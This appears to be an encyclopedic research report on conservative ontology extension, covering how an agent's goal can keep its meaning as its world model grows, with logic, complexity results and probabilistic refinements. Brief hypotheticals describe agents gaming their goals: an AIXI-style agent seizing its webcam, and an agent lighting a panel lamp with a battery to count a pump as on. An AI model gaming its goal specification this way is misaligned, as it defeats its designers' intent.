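# Conservative ontology extension for agents with fixed goal variables

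## Why an agent's goals depend on its world model

Conservative ontology extension is a proposed method for letting an artificial agent learn new concepts while its goal keeps the meaning that its designers gave it. The theory of artificial agents usually describes an agent as having a world model and a utility function. The world model consists of the variables and laws that the agent uses to represent and predict its surroundings. The utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. In many designs, the utility function takes variables of the world model as its inputs, so changing the model can also change the goal. For example, an agent whose task is to keep a room at 20 degrees must have some variable for the room's temperature.

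The variables that a utility function reads are the agent's goal variables. The ontology of a world model is the list of all its variables together with the values they can take, in other words everything the model can represent. (In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, and the borrowing is a loose one.)

*Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on agents that revise their causal models, represents utility as a variable, UTIL, in a causal model M. Given a context u, which sets the background factors that M does not explain, the equations of M determine the value of every variable. The value x of UTIL is the utility of the situation. In this framework, the goal variables are those that enter the equation for UTIL. A different model may assign the same situation a different utility. If the new model lacks the variables used in the original equation for UTIL, it assigns the situation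 no utility at all.

A goal-directed agent can fail even when its goal is harmless and its ontology is adequate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination, so the drone sets a pizza down in traffic. The map has a place for the destination, but the entry there is wrong. Better data would correct the entry without changing what the goal means. The problem is different when the agent learns that its list of variables is itself wrong.

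### The diamond maximizer

The standard example in this literature is the diamond maximizer, a hypothetical agent whose goal is to turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains the choice of goal. Diamond seems to have a crisp definition that doesn't depend on settling what human happiness is: the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example also assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor separate from the physical world it acts on, and meets no other agents like itself. These assumptions leave only the task of connecting the word "diamond" to something in the agent's world model, which is still hard.

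Ontology identification is the task of finding what a goal refers to inside a world model that the designers do not know in advance. Arbital divides the difficulty into an unknown substrate and an unknown representation.

If the substrate is unknown, the designers do not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. A carbon atom is an atom with six protons. Protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something physicists have not yet found. Intuitively, it should be possible to specify carbon to an agent without mentioning quarks, since chemists worked with carbon for a long time without knowing about them. But that intuition is hard to turn into a definition that a program can run.

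If the designers don't know how an agent's model represents the world, they may be unable to find the diamonds in it even if they know all of physics. Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its observations and rewards, and each hypothesis is a program that takes in actions and outputs predictions. The designers can interpret the predictions, because these have to match data from a source such as a webcam, but they have no comparable way to interpret what happens inside the program. In one deliberately extreme case, a program might predict the webcam data well because it simulates a universe in which an advanced civilization works out the predictions. A utility function that counted real diamonds would then have to decode the civilization's thoughts and find the concept of diamond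 among them.

This is why AIXI can only maximize functions of its own inputs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the design from rewards to any continuous utility function, but that function is still defined over histories of actions and percepts. An agent with a goal about webcam images could satisfy it by taking control of the webcam.

A working agent would probably run into the representation version much sooner than the substrate version, though the substrate version is easier to picture. No realistic agent models the world atom by atom. It would reason about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would keep looking for more efficient ways to store what it knows. A better way to encode diamonds is a computational discovery, and Arbital predicts that discoveries of that kind will come long before any new physics.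 The problem can therefore arise even if the agent never overturns existing science.

### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) examines the same difficulty in an agent that is already operating. Suppose the designers specify a utility function by hand, assigning a value to each state of a model. They can do this for a model they wrote themselves, but perhaps not for one the agent learned from experience, which they may not understand. A natural approach is therefore to start the agent with a model they understand, O₀, and let it upgrade later to a successor, O₁. The utility function maps the states of O₀ to real numbers, so it assigns no values to the states of O₁. Once the agent believes that O₁ is more accurate, it faces an ontological crisis, meaning that its goal is not well defined in the world model it now holds. It cannot plan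 until the goal is defined in O₁.

De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics, whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the motion of atoms. If a quantum model replaces this one, atoms are no longer basic objects and have no sharp boundaries, and the new model may not mention them at all. In that case, the agent's utility is defined by temperature, which is defined by something the new model lacks.

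An agent could avoid the crisis by never changing its model. De Blanc dismisses this option in half a sentence, saying that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. That seems right, but it leaves out how fixed ontologies fail, which is the most instructive thing about them.

### A frozen world model: AIXI-atomic

In a frozen world model, the variables never change. The agent can change its beliefs, but it can only hold beliefs that it can state in those variables. Arbital discusses a hypothetical agent of this type, called AIXI-atomic.

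Designers in about 1900 might know that matter consists of atoms but know nothing about nuclei. They could make each of their agent's hypotheses a simulated universe of classical atoms in one common format. Each atom is a record containing a number for its type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the records of type 6 whose list contains exactly four others of type 6. The designers avoid the representation problem by requiring every hypothesis to use this format, so the function runs on any future the agent can consider.

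The agent starts with a probability for each atomic universe and revises the probabilities as webcam data come in. It outputs the action with the highest expected number of diamond-bound carbon atoms over some finite period, averaged across all the universes it still considers possible. The Arbital example needs two concessions to work. Classical physics fails even on everyday phenomena (for example, it implies that a hot body radiates without limit at short wavelengths), so the designers are allowed to patch the laws until they reproduce everything known in 1900. An atomic universe also does not specify where the agent is, so the designers supply a fixed rule that translates the simulated photons reaching the simulated webcam into webcam data.

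Suppose this agent runs in the real universe and sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses contain a nucleus, but some contain computers, since a computer can be built from classical atoms. The simplest atomic universe that fits the new data contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam receives. The agent gives simpler hypotheses more weight, so it favors this one over a list of separate patches, even though it seems absurd to a human. The list would grow with every new experiment, whereas a description of the computer and its program has a fixed length.

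The agent's predictions may then be excellent, but its goal goes wrong. According to the winning hypothesis, the diamonds in our world are data inside a machine. The utility function counts records of type 6 in the outer universe, where the machine stands, and not the data inside it. AIXI-atomic will therefore choose its actions for their effect on diamond outside the simulation, in a place that does not exist. Arbital does not predict what that behaviour would look like.

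An agent that assigns zero probability to the real universe acts as though it were indifferent to what happens there. The expected utility of an action a is the sum of P(h) · U(h, a) over all hypotheses h, where P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis and U(h, a) is the utility of the action if the hypothesis is true. AIXI-atomic assigns P(h) = 0 to every universe of quarks, so these universes add nothing to the sum. A second agent might believe in quarks but have a utility function that returns the same constant c for every outcome in a quark universe. For this agent, the quark universes add c times their total probability to the expected utility of every action, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The two agents therefore behave identically.

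Forum discussion of de Blanc's paper generalized the point. If designers write an agent's prior probabilities and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. When the world does not fit it, an agent whose hypotheses are too narrow makes steadily worse predictions, while one whose hypotheses are rich enough reconstructs its observations out of the original variables, as AIXI-atomic does. Neither case causes an ontological crisis, because the utility function still returns a number for everything the agent believes in. De Blanc's agent at least reaches a point where its goal visibly fails to apply, but an agent with a fixed ontology gets no such signal. Its designers would have to notice from outside that its utilities no longer referred to anything they cared about.

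Building modern physics into the agent's world model does not remove the difficulty. Physicists have worked with quantum fields for about a century, and a design that assumes nothing is more fundamental could be wrong in the same way as a design based on the physics of 1900, though this is less likely.

A commenter on Arbital's own page raises a serious objection to this whole line of argument. The commenter argues that the diamond example is so simple that it tempts people to write a definition of diamond directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees is hopeless for any goal that matters. On this view, a realistic agent would learn what a word refers to from experience, and whatever mechanism taught it the meaning of "programmer" could teach it again under a new physical theory. The objection is right that AIXI-atomic refutes a design nobody intends to build, but it is weaker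 against the underlying problem. A learned concept also occupies some variable in some model, and this solution assumes that the learning mechanism will find the same referent after the model changes. That may well be true of many concepts. The commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, and objects mainly to this way of attacking it.

### A free world model and the rebinding problem

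At the other extreme, the agent may revise or replace any variable in its world model, including goal variables. Such a free world model places no limit on what the agent can learn, but someone or something must reattach the utility function to the model after each change. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem.

In the diamond case, the common-sense answer is that when the evidence for nuclei arrives, the agent should conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, that bonds are "really" shared electrons, and that its utility function should count those structures from now on. De Blanc had already published a procedure for translating a utility function from one model to another, though he called it ad hoc and it applies only to a restricted class of small models. Arbital's claim that no one had a formula that would yield this behaviour,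 or even a candidate for one, is therefore slightly too strong.

Physics offers many cases where common sense gives less guidance. Suppose an agent's goal is to maximize pleasure over time, and it then discovers from relativity that clocks in relative motion disagree. The old goal does not specify whose time counts. An agent that settled the question badly might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move. The diamond maximizer faces a similar question about isotopes, because "carbon" in its old model did not distinguish carbon-14 from carbon-12. A mistaken rebinding may also be hard to notice. If the new utility function resembles the old one with a few errors, the agent will still behave sensibly in most situations, and its designers will have little reason to check for mistakes.

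Arbital sketches some approaches to rebinding. One is to limit the agent to models in a language that humans can search, such as causal networks, and write a program that searches for anything matching a structural description, including details such as bonds with four objects of the same kind in a tetrahedral arrangement. The designers could rerun the program whenever the model changes. Another is to have the agent ask its programmers whenever the new referent is unclear. That only helps if the agent can still identify them. "Programmer" is also a concept in the world model, so it may be lost when the model replaces carbon atoms with quantum fields.

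More recent work has produced theorems for special cases. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models assign the same probabilities to observable quantities X₁ and X₂ but explain them by different hidden variables. It assumes that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of either agent's hidden variable. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if X₁ alone determines her variable and X₂ alone does too. The condition is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from each.

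Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Distant portions of the gas all have the same temperature, so any one of them reveals it, and given the temperature, their detailed states are independent. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent therefore looks better off than he suggested. As long as the classical and quantum models agree about the relevant measurements, temperature should carry over, even though the atoms beneath it do not. The theorem does not support the same conclusion for goal variables in general. For many probability distributions, no variable meets the conditions, even approximately, and the theorem does not apply where an old and a new model disagree about the observations that matter to the goal.

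*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function that maps the features of one ontology exactly to those of another. This definition specifies what a successful translation would be, but it doesn't give an agent a procedure for recovering its goal in an arbitrary new model. There is still no accepted general rule for rebinding a goal to a new model, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, list ontological crises among the open problems for agents that are smaller than the world they have to model.

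### The compromise

Both extremes treat the world model as a single thing that the designers either lock or leave open. AIXI-atomic both predicts and evaluates in terms of classical atoms, and the restriction on prediction is what leads it to the giant computer. One could instead let the agent build any model it likes for prediction, but require it to assign value only through the concepts it had at the start. A diamond maximizer of this kind could learn about protons, neutrons and electron shells and use them in its plans, but its utility function would still depend only on the old variables, carbon atoms and the bonds between them.

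A commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, proposes almost exactly this under a short post by Stuart Armstrong, which LessWrong's *ontological crisis* page dates to 13 January 2016. The commenter asks whether one could permanently tie an agent to its original ontology when it evaluates its utility function, while letting it build whatever other models it needs, and tries the idea on three agents. An agent raised in a simulation discovers this, but still judges its decisions as if the simulated level were what mattered. An agent raised on selected information comes to understand more than that information covered, but judges its decisions only by their effect on the simplified concepts it started with. An agent raised in the ordinary world learns that its physics was wrong, but still values what it valued under the old physics.

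The example of selected information suggests a risk in anchoring an agent's values to its initial concepts. If those concepts were too simple, the agent would understand a harm that falls outside them but give it no weight. The commenter also describes a less strict variant, in which the agent may restate its values in the new ontology only after it finds a mapping under which the old and new versions give the same answers to questions of value. If it never finds one, it keeps the old concepts permanently. The commenter doesn't specify how the agent would check the answers or which questions it would use.

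Contributors to the same forum have observed that people seem to work in roughly this way, keeping their everyday concepts and preferences and adding rules from modern physics where these improve a prediction, without deciding which arrangements of particles amount to pain. Demski and Garrabrant remark that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs, so human values can survive a revolution in the underlying physics. In a footnote, they add that they would also like to know what happens when the high-level models themselves change. Arbital notes in passing that rebinding might become manageable for some limited systems if routine updates left certain levels of the model intact or came with a defined relation between the old model and the new.

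These remarks support a similar idea, but no one has developed them into a single research programme. None of them specifies how an agent should work out the value of its old variable "carbon atom" from a state described in protons and electrons. Without such a link, the utility function has no input. Conservative ontology extension is meant to supply this link while the rest of the model grows.

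Whether conservative ontology extension is worth doing depends on two questions. The first is how much of what an unrestricted agent could learn and achieve is still possible for an agent that may add variables and draw finer distinctions but may not change the variables in its goal. The second is whether those goal variables keep the meaning the designers intended. An agent can keep a variable, its name and its place in the utility function, and the variable can still stop referring to what the designers had in mind, either because new distinctions divide the old concept in a way they never considered or because the agent's own actions change what the variable tracks.

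## What makes an extension conservative

In logic, a theory is a set of sentences in a fixed vocabulary. Suppose a theory T₂ adds new words and sentences to a theory T₁. T₂ is a conservative extension of T₁ if every sentence in the old vocabulary that follows from T₂ already follows from T₁. The new sentences may have any consequences for the new words, provided they don't prove or disprove any sentence in the old vocabulary that T₁ left undecided.

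Consider a theory with a single word, "on", which applies to a pump. The theory implies only that the pump is on or off. An engineer then adds a valve, which is open or closed. Pump and valve together have four possible states, and the pump can still be on or off, so the extension is conservative. Some laws about the valve keep it that way:

| Added to the pump theory | States that remain possible (pump/valve) | Conservative? |
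|---|---|---|
| The valve is open or closed | on/open, on/closed, off/open, off/closed | Yes |
| The valve is always open | on/open, off/open | Yes |
| An open valve means the pump is on | on/open, on/closed, off/closed | Yes |
| Both of these laws | on/open | No |

Neither law alone settles anything about the pump, but together they imply that the pump is on, which the original theory left open. An agent that acquires concepts one at a time must therefore check each new law against everything it has already added, not only against the theory it began with.

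### A stronger version, and definitions

A stricter definition concerns the situations a theory allows. Logicians call these situations models of the theory, but this report calls them structures to avoid confusion with an agent's world model. T₂ is a model-conservative extension of T₁ if we can make every structure that satisfies T₁ also satisfy T₂ just by choosing meanings for the new words. The pump theory allows a structure in which the pump is off, but no valve position in that structure satisfies both valve laws, so the extension fails this test too.

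The two definitions can disagree. *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* (Lutz, Walther and Wolter, 2007) gives an example, adapted here to pumps. The old theory says that every pump sends power to some pump and signals to some pump. The new theory adds that every pump sends power to some red pump and signals to some pump that is not red. A lone pump that sends both to itself satisfies the old theory, but it would have to be both red and not red to satisfy the new one, so the extension is not model-conservative. The extension is still conservative under the first definition if that definition considers only sentences in ALC, a basic description logic (a formal language for writing ontologies), because ALC cannot express that the same pump receives both the power and the signals.

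This matters for an agent because a utility function takes states, not sentences, as input. If the function assigns different utilities to two states that the agent's language cannot distinguish, an extension could pass the first test and still rule out a state with high utility, which the stricter version prevents.

With the first version, the answer depends on the choice of language even in ordinary cases. Lutz and colleagues give another example, an ontology of university lectures in which every lecture has a subject. An editor adds that each introductory lecture on theoretical computer science covers automata theory and complexity theory, and that these are different subjects. It follows that each such lecture has at least two subjects. That conclusion uses only old words, so the extension is not conservative in a language that can express counting. It is conservative in a language without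 counting, because nobody can state the conclusion there. A diamond maximizer's utility function counts atoms, so its extensions need to be tested in a language that can express numbers.

The simplest extension that is always conservative is a definition, as Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2018) prove in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*. A definition adds a new word A to a theory T₁, with the sentence that A applies to exactly the things to which some old expression C applies. If an old-vocabulary sentence does not follow from T₁, some structure satisfies T₁ and makes that sentence false. We can extend this structure by having A apply to whatever C applies to. The old words keep their meanings, so the sentence is still false, and the structure now also satisfies the definition. The sentence therefore does not follow from the extended theory either.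 The same construction works for every structure that satisfies T₁, so a definitional extension is model-conservative too.

A definition that explains a new word using old ones only adds an abbreviation. If "standby" means that the pump is off, anyone can replace the word with its definition and lose nothing. Abbreviations can make an agent's reasoning faster, but they don't let it distinguish states that it could not distinguish before. To learn about nuclei, a diamond maximizer needs new words that its old vocabulary cannot define. It also needs a definition in the other direction, one that explains the old term "carbon atom" using protons. Such a definition is not automatically conservative, because the new theory may already have consequences for protons.

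### Checking an extension

Much of what is known about testing for conservativeness comes from ontology engineering, the construction of large formal vocabularies for fields such as medicine. SNOMED CT, a healthcare ontology, has more than 300,000 concept names. An editor who adds fifty more wants to be sure that they do not change what the ontology implies about unrelated diseases, but the ontology is too large for anyone to check this by reading.

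In *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006) proposed conservative extension as the formal version of this requirement and determined how hard it is to test in ALC. The problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer, but in the worst case the running time grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input of size n. If the extension is not conservative, the algorithm can also produce a witness, a description that something could satisfy before the addition and nothing can satisfy after it.

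Ghilardi and colleagues give an example about web services. The original ontology implies that every web service has a provider, an input and an output. A developer adds a special class of service that takes an integer and an array as inputs, and specifies that no integer is an array. This extension is conservative. The developer then adds that services in the special class also take a user ID, which is neither an integer nor an array. This second extension is not conservative over the first. The witness is a service in the special class whose inputs are all integers or arrays, which the second extension rules out. Ghilardi and colleagues do not treat this as an error, since the developer may have intended it and can examine the witness before deciding whether to keep the change.

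Their finer analysis is more encouraging for an agent that learns in small steps, because the running time is doubly exponential only in the size of the addition and singly exponential in the size of the old ontology. Ordinary reasoning in ALC already takes exponential time in the worst case, so checking a small addition to a large ontology takes little extra time. But if the developer wants to protect only some of the old words, the problem becomes doubly exponential in the size of the old ontology, even when the addition is one short, fixed sentence.

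An agent with fixed goal variables has to protect only those variables and may revise its other beliefs freely. It could use the easier test, which protects the whole old vocabulary. Any extension that passes would be safe for the goal variables, but the agent would reject many useful extensions that change only its beliefs about other things.

Richer languages can make the exact test harder. Lutz and colleagues showed that adding counting and reversed relations to ALC leaves the worst case at double exponential, but that also adding names for individual objects makes the problem undecidable. The undecidability result covers OWL DL, a standard language for ontologies on the web. The model-theoretic version is already undecidable in ALC. *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (2021) proves a triple-exponential lower bound for ALC with names but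 neither counting nor reversed relations. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (Jung, Koopmann and Knorr, 2025) lists the known results for several of these languages. *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments* (2017) shows that the problem is undecidable in first-order logic, even when sentences may use only two variables.

| Language | What it can express | Worst case for the exact test | Source |
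|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic EL | "and" and "some", without circular definitions | Polynomial time | Botoeva and colleagues |
| EL | "and" and "some" | Exponential time | Jung, Koopmann and Knorr |
| ALC | EL plus "not", "or" and "only" | Double exponential | Ghilardi and colleagues |
| ALCQI | ALC plus counting and reversed relations | Double exponential | Lutz and colleagues |
| ALCO | ALC plus names for individuals | At least triple exponential | Jung, Koopmann and Knorr |
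| ALCQIO | All of the above | Undecidable | Lutz and colleagues |

The first row matters in practice because many biomedical ontologies, including SNOMED CT, are acyclic EL or close to it, as Botoeva and colleagues point out. In that language, every difference between two versions involves a statement with at least one concept name on one side. A program can therefore list the affected names for an editor instead of an infinite set of changed consequences.

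For more expressive languages, engineers usually use a test that is sufficient for conservativity but not necessary. The most common is locality, which *Syntactic vs. Semantic Locality* (2012) describes as a condition on single sentences. A new sentence is local if interpreting every new word as applying to nothing makes it true whatever the old words mean. Another version of the test interprets every new word as applying to everything. If one of these interpretations makes all the new sentences true, the extension is conservative, because any old structure can be extended to a new one by interpreting the new words that way. In the pump theory, "an open valve means the pump is on" is true if nothing counts as open, and "the valve is always open" is true if everything does. Neither interpretation makes both true, so the pair fails the test.

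A version of the locality test that looks only at the form of each sentence runs in polynomial time. *Ontology Module Extraction via Datalog Reasoning* (2014) describes such methods as easy to implement and surprisingly effective, though stricter than most applications require. This strictness is a serious problem for an agent with a fixed goal. For example, the link "the pump is on exactly when the motor draws current" defines an old word by a new one. If nothing counts as drawing current, the link implies that the pump is off, and if everything does, it implies that the pump is on. The test rejects the link under both interpretations, although the link by itself is conservative. Locality suits additions that introduce new concepts alongside the old ones, but it rejects the kind of sentence that would connect "carbon atom" to protons.

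One can also check fewer consequences. Prudhomme, De Colle and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology*, linked a vocabulary for recording where data come from to a general-purpose ontology. Since the full test is undecidable for their language, they checked only whether the links created new relations of the form "every A is a B" within either ontology. In their example of a failing link, the provenance vocabulary has the classes Entity and Agent but does not imply that every agent is an entity. Equating Entity with the other ontology's class of continuants (things that persist through time) and making Agent a subclass of continuants would imply it.

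The weaker test can miss new consequences. Prudhomme and colleagues report that their links exposed small mistakes in the provenance vocabulary's standard example data, although the data were consistent with the vocabulary alone. If those examples used only the vocabulary's own terms, the links ruled out a situation that the old ontology allowed, so the extension was not conservative in the full sense. The new consequence was welcome here, but an agent relying on the same test could just as easily acquire an unwelcome one.

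These results all concern languages designed to make reasoning manageable. A learned world model is unlikely to be in such a language, and if its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, no general test for conservativeness will exist. Restricting how an agent adds variables, so that every permitted addition is conservative, may be more practical than letting it add anything and testing the result.

### Extensions with probabilities

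Logic can show which statements a theory proves or refutes, but an agent also needs to know how likely the others are. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed a framework with probabilities, in which a world model is a triple M = (F, E, Q). F is a set of features, each with a label and a set of possible values, such as temperature with the positive real numbers. A feature may have no value in some situations (white light has no height) or several at once (white light has many frequencies). E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values that the model covers. Q is a probability distribution over E, possibly a partial one. For example, the ideal gas law gives the temperature of a gas from its pressure, volume and amount, but it gives no probability for the pressure itself.

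A new model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) is a refinement of M if there is a map q that assigns an old environment to each new environment in some subset of E*, and if every old environment has at least one new environment assigned to it. The map q is a projection map: it specifies which old state each new state counts as. It also translates the new probabilities into the old terms. To find the new probability of an old event A, given an old event B, one takes all the new environments that count as A or as B and computes

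Q*₀(A | B) = Q*(q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B)).

Armstrong requires Q*₀ to be at least as good as Q, judged by a loosely defined mix of accuracy and simplicity. A refinement may therefore change the agent's beliefs about old features, as long as it doesn't make them worse. The refinement is conservative in the probabilistic sense only if Q*₀ = Q, meaning every old event keeps its probability.

This condition is stricter than logical conservativeness. Suppose an agent thinks the pump is equally likely to be on or off, and gives equal probability to the four states of pump and valve. It then learns that an open valve means the pump is on, which rules out the state where the pump is off and the valve is open. If the agent gives equal probability to the other three states, the probability that the pump is on rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The extension is logically conservative because it doesn't imply anything new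 about whether the pump is on, but the agent's belief has changed. The agent could avoid this by giving 1/4 to each of the two states where the pump is on and 1/2 to the one where it is off. Whether it should is a question about how to assign probability to new possibilities.

Armstrong lists several ways in which a model can change, most of them with an example from physics:

| Change | Example | Beliefs about old features |
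|---|---|---|
| Better probabilities | Using the sine of an angle instead of the angle in a law of refraction | Change |
| Wider environments | Moving from training conditions to a larger set of test conditions | Same within the old environments |
| Independent added feature | Adding mild rotation to a model of planets that never collide | Same, even after the agent observes the new feature |
| Non-independent added feature | Adding electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics | Same within the matching environments, until the agent observes the new feature |
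| Feature refinement | Replacing the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation | May change |

Even an agent with a frozen world model can learn better probabilities. This learning keeps the same features but changes the agent's beliefs about them, so it is not conservative and usually should not be.

Extending a model to a wider environment is conservative only in a conditional sense. If the old model covered a pump that was on or off, and the new one also covers the case where someone has removed the pump, then the probabilities of on and off stay the same given that the pump is present. But the old model implied that the pump is always on or off. That no longer follows in the new model, so logically the new model is not an extension of the old one. A utility function that depends on whether the pump is on also needs a value for the case where it has been removed.

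An added feature may or may not be independent of the old ones. Observing an independent feature does not change any belief about the old features, so the feature is conservative in the fullest sense but does not help predict goal variables. Armstrong's formula for this requires the old beliefs to stay the same for every set of new environments that projects onto a given old event, which is too strong. Even if a valve is unrelated to a pump, learning that the state is on/open, on/closed or off/closed makes the pump 2/3 likely to be on. The condition works if it covers only observations of the new features. Adding a non-independent feature also leaves the old probabilities unchanged, but observing it gives information about the old features, so such a feature is both conservative and useful.

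Feature refinement is the least conservative addition on the list. The van der Waals equation accounts for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, so it predicts a different pressure from the ideal gas law when a gas is dense. "Pressure" still has the same role, but the agent's beliefs about it have improved, and a rule that allowed only conservative changes would forbid that improvement.

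In a later version, Armstrong replaced the map with a relation, so that one old environment can correspond to several new ones, and one new environment to several old ones. He required that the probability of any set of environments in one model be no greater than the total probability of the environments related to it in the other. When the relation is a function from new environments to old ones, these inequalities force every old event to keep its exact probability. That version therefore builds conservativeness into the definition, and Armstrong had to consider looser relations to allow for models that disagree.

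### Beliefs, definitions and best decisions

An extension can preserve the agent's beliefs about its old variables without preserving their definitions, or the other way round. In a belief-preserving extension, everything the old model implied about the old variables, including their probabilities, stays the same. In a definition-preserving extension, a fixed projection map specifies how to compute each old variable from the new states, but the agent's beliefs about those variables may change.

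Suppose an agent adds a variable for motor current and defines the pump as "on" when the current is above two amperes. If it learns that the current never exceeds one ampere, it will conclude that the pump is always off. This changes the agent's belief but not its definition of "on", which is how learning should work. Preserving a goal depends much more on keeping its definition fixed than on keeping beliefs fixed. For example, a diamond maximizer does not change its goal when it discovers that the universe contains less diamond than it thought.

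An agent can add a new variable conservatively, leaving its old beliefs unchanged, and then revise those beliefs in the enlarged model as evidence comes in. The later revision does not have to be conservative.

When an agent replaces its theory instead of adding to it, conservativeness rules out new conclusions in the old vocabulary but doesn't prevent the loss of old ones. Prudhomme and colleagues describe a complementary condition, which logicians call interpretability. An old ontology is interpretable in a new one if the new one, together with definitions of the old terms, implies everything the old one did. If classical chemistry were interpretable in quantum physics, every old law about carbon atoms would follow from the new physics and a definition of "carbon atom". Interpretability fails, as it should, where the old laws were only approximately true.

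Constantin, in *Extension & Universality* (2015), proposes preserving the agent's choices instead. If an agent changes its ontology well and picks the best map between the old version and the new, its old utility function should stay mostly intact, and "the best decision remains the best decision". Her example is a statistical model that predicts exam scores from demographic variables by minimizing the sum of squared errors. Adding a variable that reduces the errors improves the model by its old standard, but changing the standard, for instance by also penalizing the new variable's coefficient, is not necessarily an improvement. Constantin adds that her statements still need to be made precise.

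Taken literally, the criterion would remove most of the benefit of learning. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if a field is watered and 0 otherwise. In its old model, running the pump works 60% of the time and sending a water truck works 70% of the time, so the truck is the best decision. The agent then adds a variable for the pump's valve, which is open 60% of the time. The pump always works when the valve is open and never when it is closed, so the agent's old belief that the pump works 60% of the time overall still holds. But an agent that can see the valve should run the pump when it is open and send the truck when it is closed, which succeeds with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. If the truck had to remain the best decision in every case, the probability of success would stay at 0.7.

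The same holds for any new variable that the agent can observe but not influence. Let V(a) be the expected utility of action a in the old model, with a₀ the best action. Let V(a | x) be the expected utility of a when the new variable has the value x, which occurs with probability P(x). An agent that observes the variable before acting has expected utility Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ V(a | x). If a₀ is still the best action for every x, this equals Σₓ P(x) · V(a₀ | x), which is V(a₀) in a belief-preserving extension, so the agent gains nothing. Observing the variable has value only if it changes the agent's action for some x. The agent could still gain from actions it could not describe before, such as opening the valve, but only if the criterion allowed them to displace the old best decision.

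A weaker reading of Constantin's criterion is more plausible. An agent that cannot observe the new variables should choose among its old actions as it did before. In the watering example, it should still send the truck if it can't see the valve. An extension meets this requirement automatically if it preserves the definition of the goal and the agent's beliefs about what each old action leads to. Her example fits this reading better than the literal one, because the improved statistical model makes different predictions for individual students, and only the standard for judging them stays the same.

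### What the old words refer to

A belief-preserving extension preserves the old theory's conclusions, but not necessarily what its words refer to. Suppose the agent adds a variable for an indicator lamp on the control panel and the sentence "the pump is on exactly when the lamp is lit". This extension is conservative because the lamp can be lit or dark, so the pump can still be on or off. But if the agent's goal is to have the pump on and it treats this sentence as the definition of "on", it can achieve its goal by connecting the lamp to a battery.

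The lamp passes the test because the original theory implies almost nothing about the pump. A richer theory would give more protection. If it also implied that the tank fills whenever the pump is on, and the agent knew that the lamp can be lit while the tank stays empty, the link would contradict what the agent knew. Conservativeness therefore gives the least protection to the goal variables the agent knows least about, such as those its designers gave it before it had learned much.

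Prudhomme and colleagues write that a conservative link leaves the meaning of terms unchanged, "at least with respect to how those terms are related in a subsumption hierarchy". This means that a term keeps its place among the other terms. That may be enough for a catalogue of medical concepts, because doctors already know what the words refer to. But an agent that has access to a word's meaning only through its world model cannot check that meaning independently.

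Armstrong is more optimistic about what a rich model can do. He accepts that features by themselves are only labels with sets of values, so temperature and the frequency of a light are formally identical. But he argues that with enough features, the probabilities connecting them largely determine what the labels can mean. If a model contains the ideal gas law, the features in that law must be related in the same way as pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, whatever they are called. This argument is reasonable, and it explains why the lamp would fail in a richer theory. But the gas law doesn't fully determine what its labels mean, because pressure and volume enter it only as a product. Exchanging the two labels leaves the law just as true, so an agent whose goal was to keep the pressure low could satisfy the same law while keeping the volume low instead.

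## How beliefs about the old variables should change

When an agent adds a variable, it has to assign probabilities to possibilities it had never considered. The pump example did not show how it should do this. Economists and philosophers study this question as a problem of awareness growth, which occurs when an agent begins to consider a possibility it previously could not represent.

Suppose a repair robot has to find out why a machine has stopped. Its world model contains two mutually exclusive causes, a battery fault with probability 0.6 and a wiring fault with probability 0.4. The robot then discovers that the machine runs software, which can also fail.

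### Why ordinary updating gives no answer

The standard Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalization. When an agent learns that A is true, its new probability for any proposition B is its old conditional probability P(B | A), which equals P(A and B)/P(A). Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, split the rule into two parts. The agent becomes certain of A, and every probability conditional on A stays the same. Both parts require the agent to have already had a probability for A. The robot had none for "the software has failed", so it cannot apply the rule to that proposition.

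Learning something else first would not help. The robot was certain that the fault lay in the battery or the wiring, and conditionalization never lowers a probability of 1. If the robot only conditionalized, its probability for a software fault would stay at zero whatever the machine's logs contained.

Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it probability zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that an agent who gives an event probability zero is certain it will not happen and would bet everything on that. An agent who is unaware of the event is also unaware of its opposite and has no such confidence.

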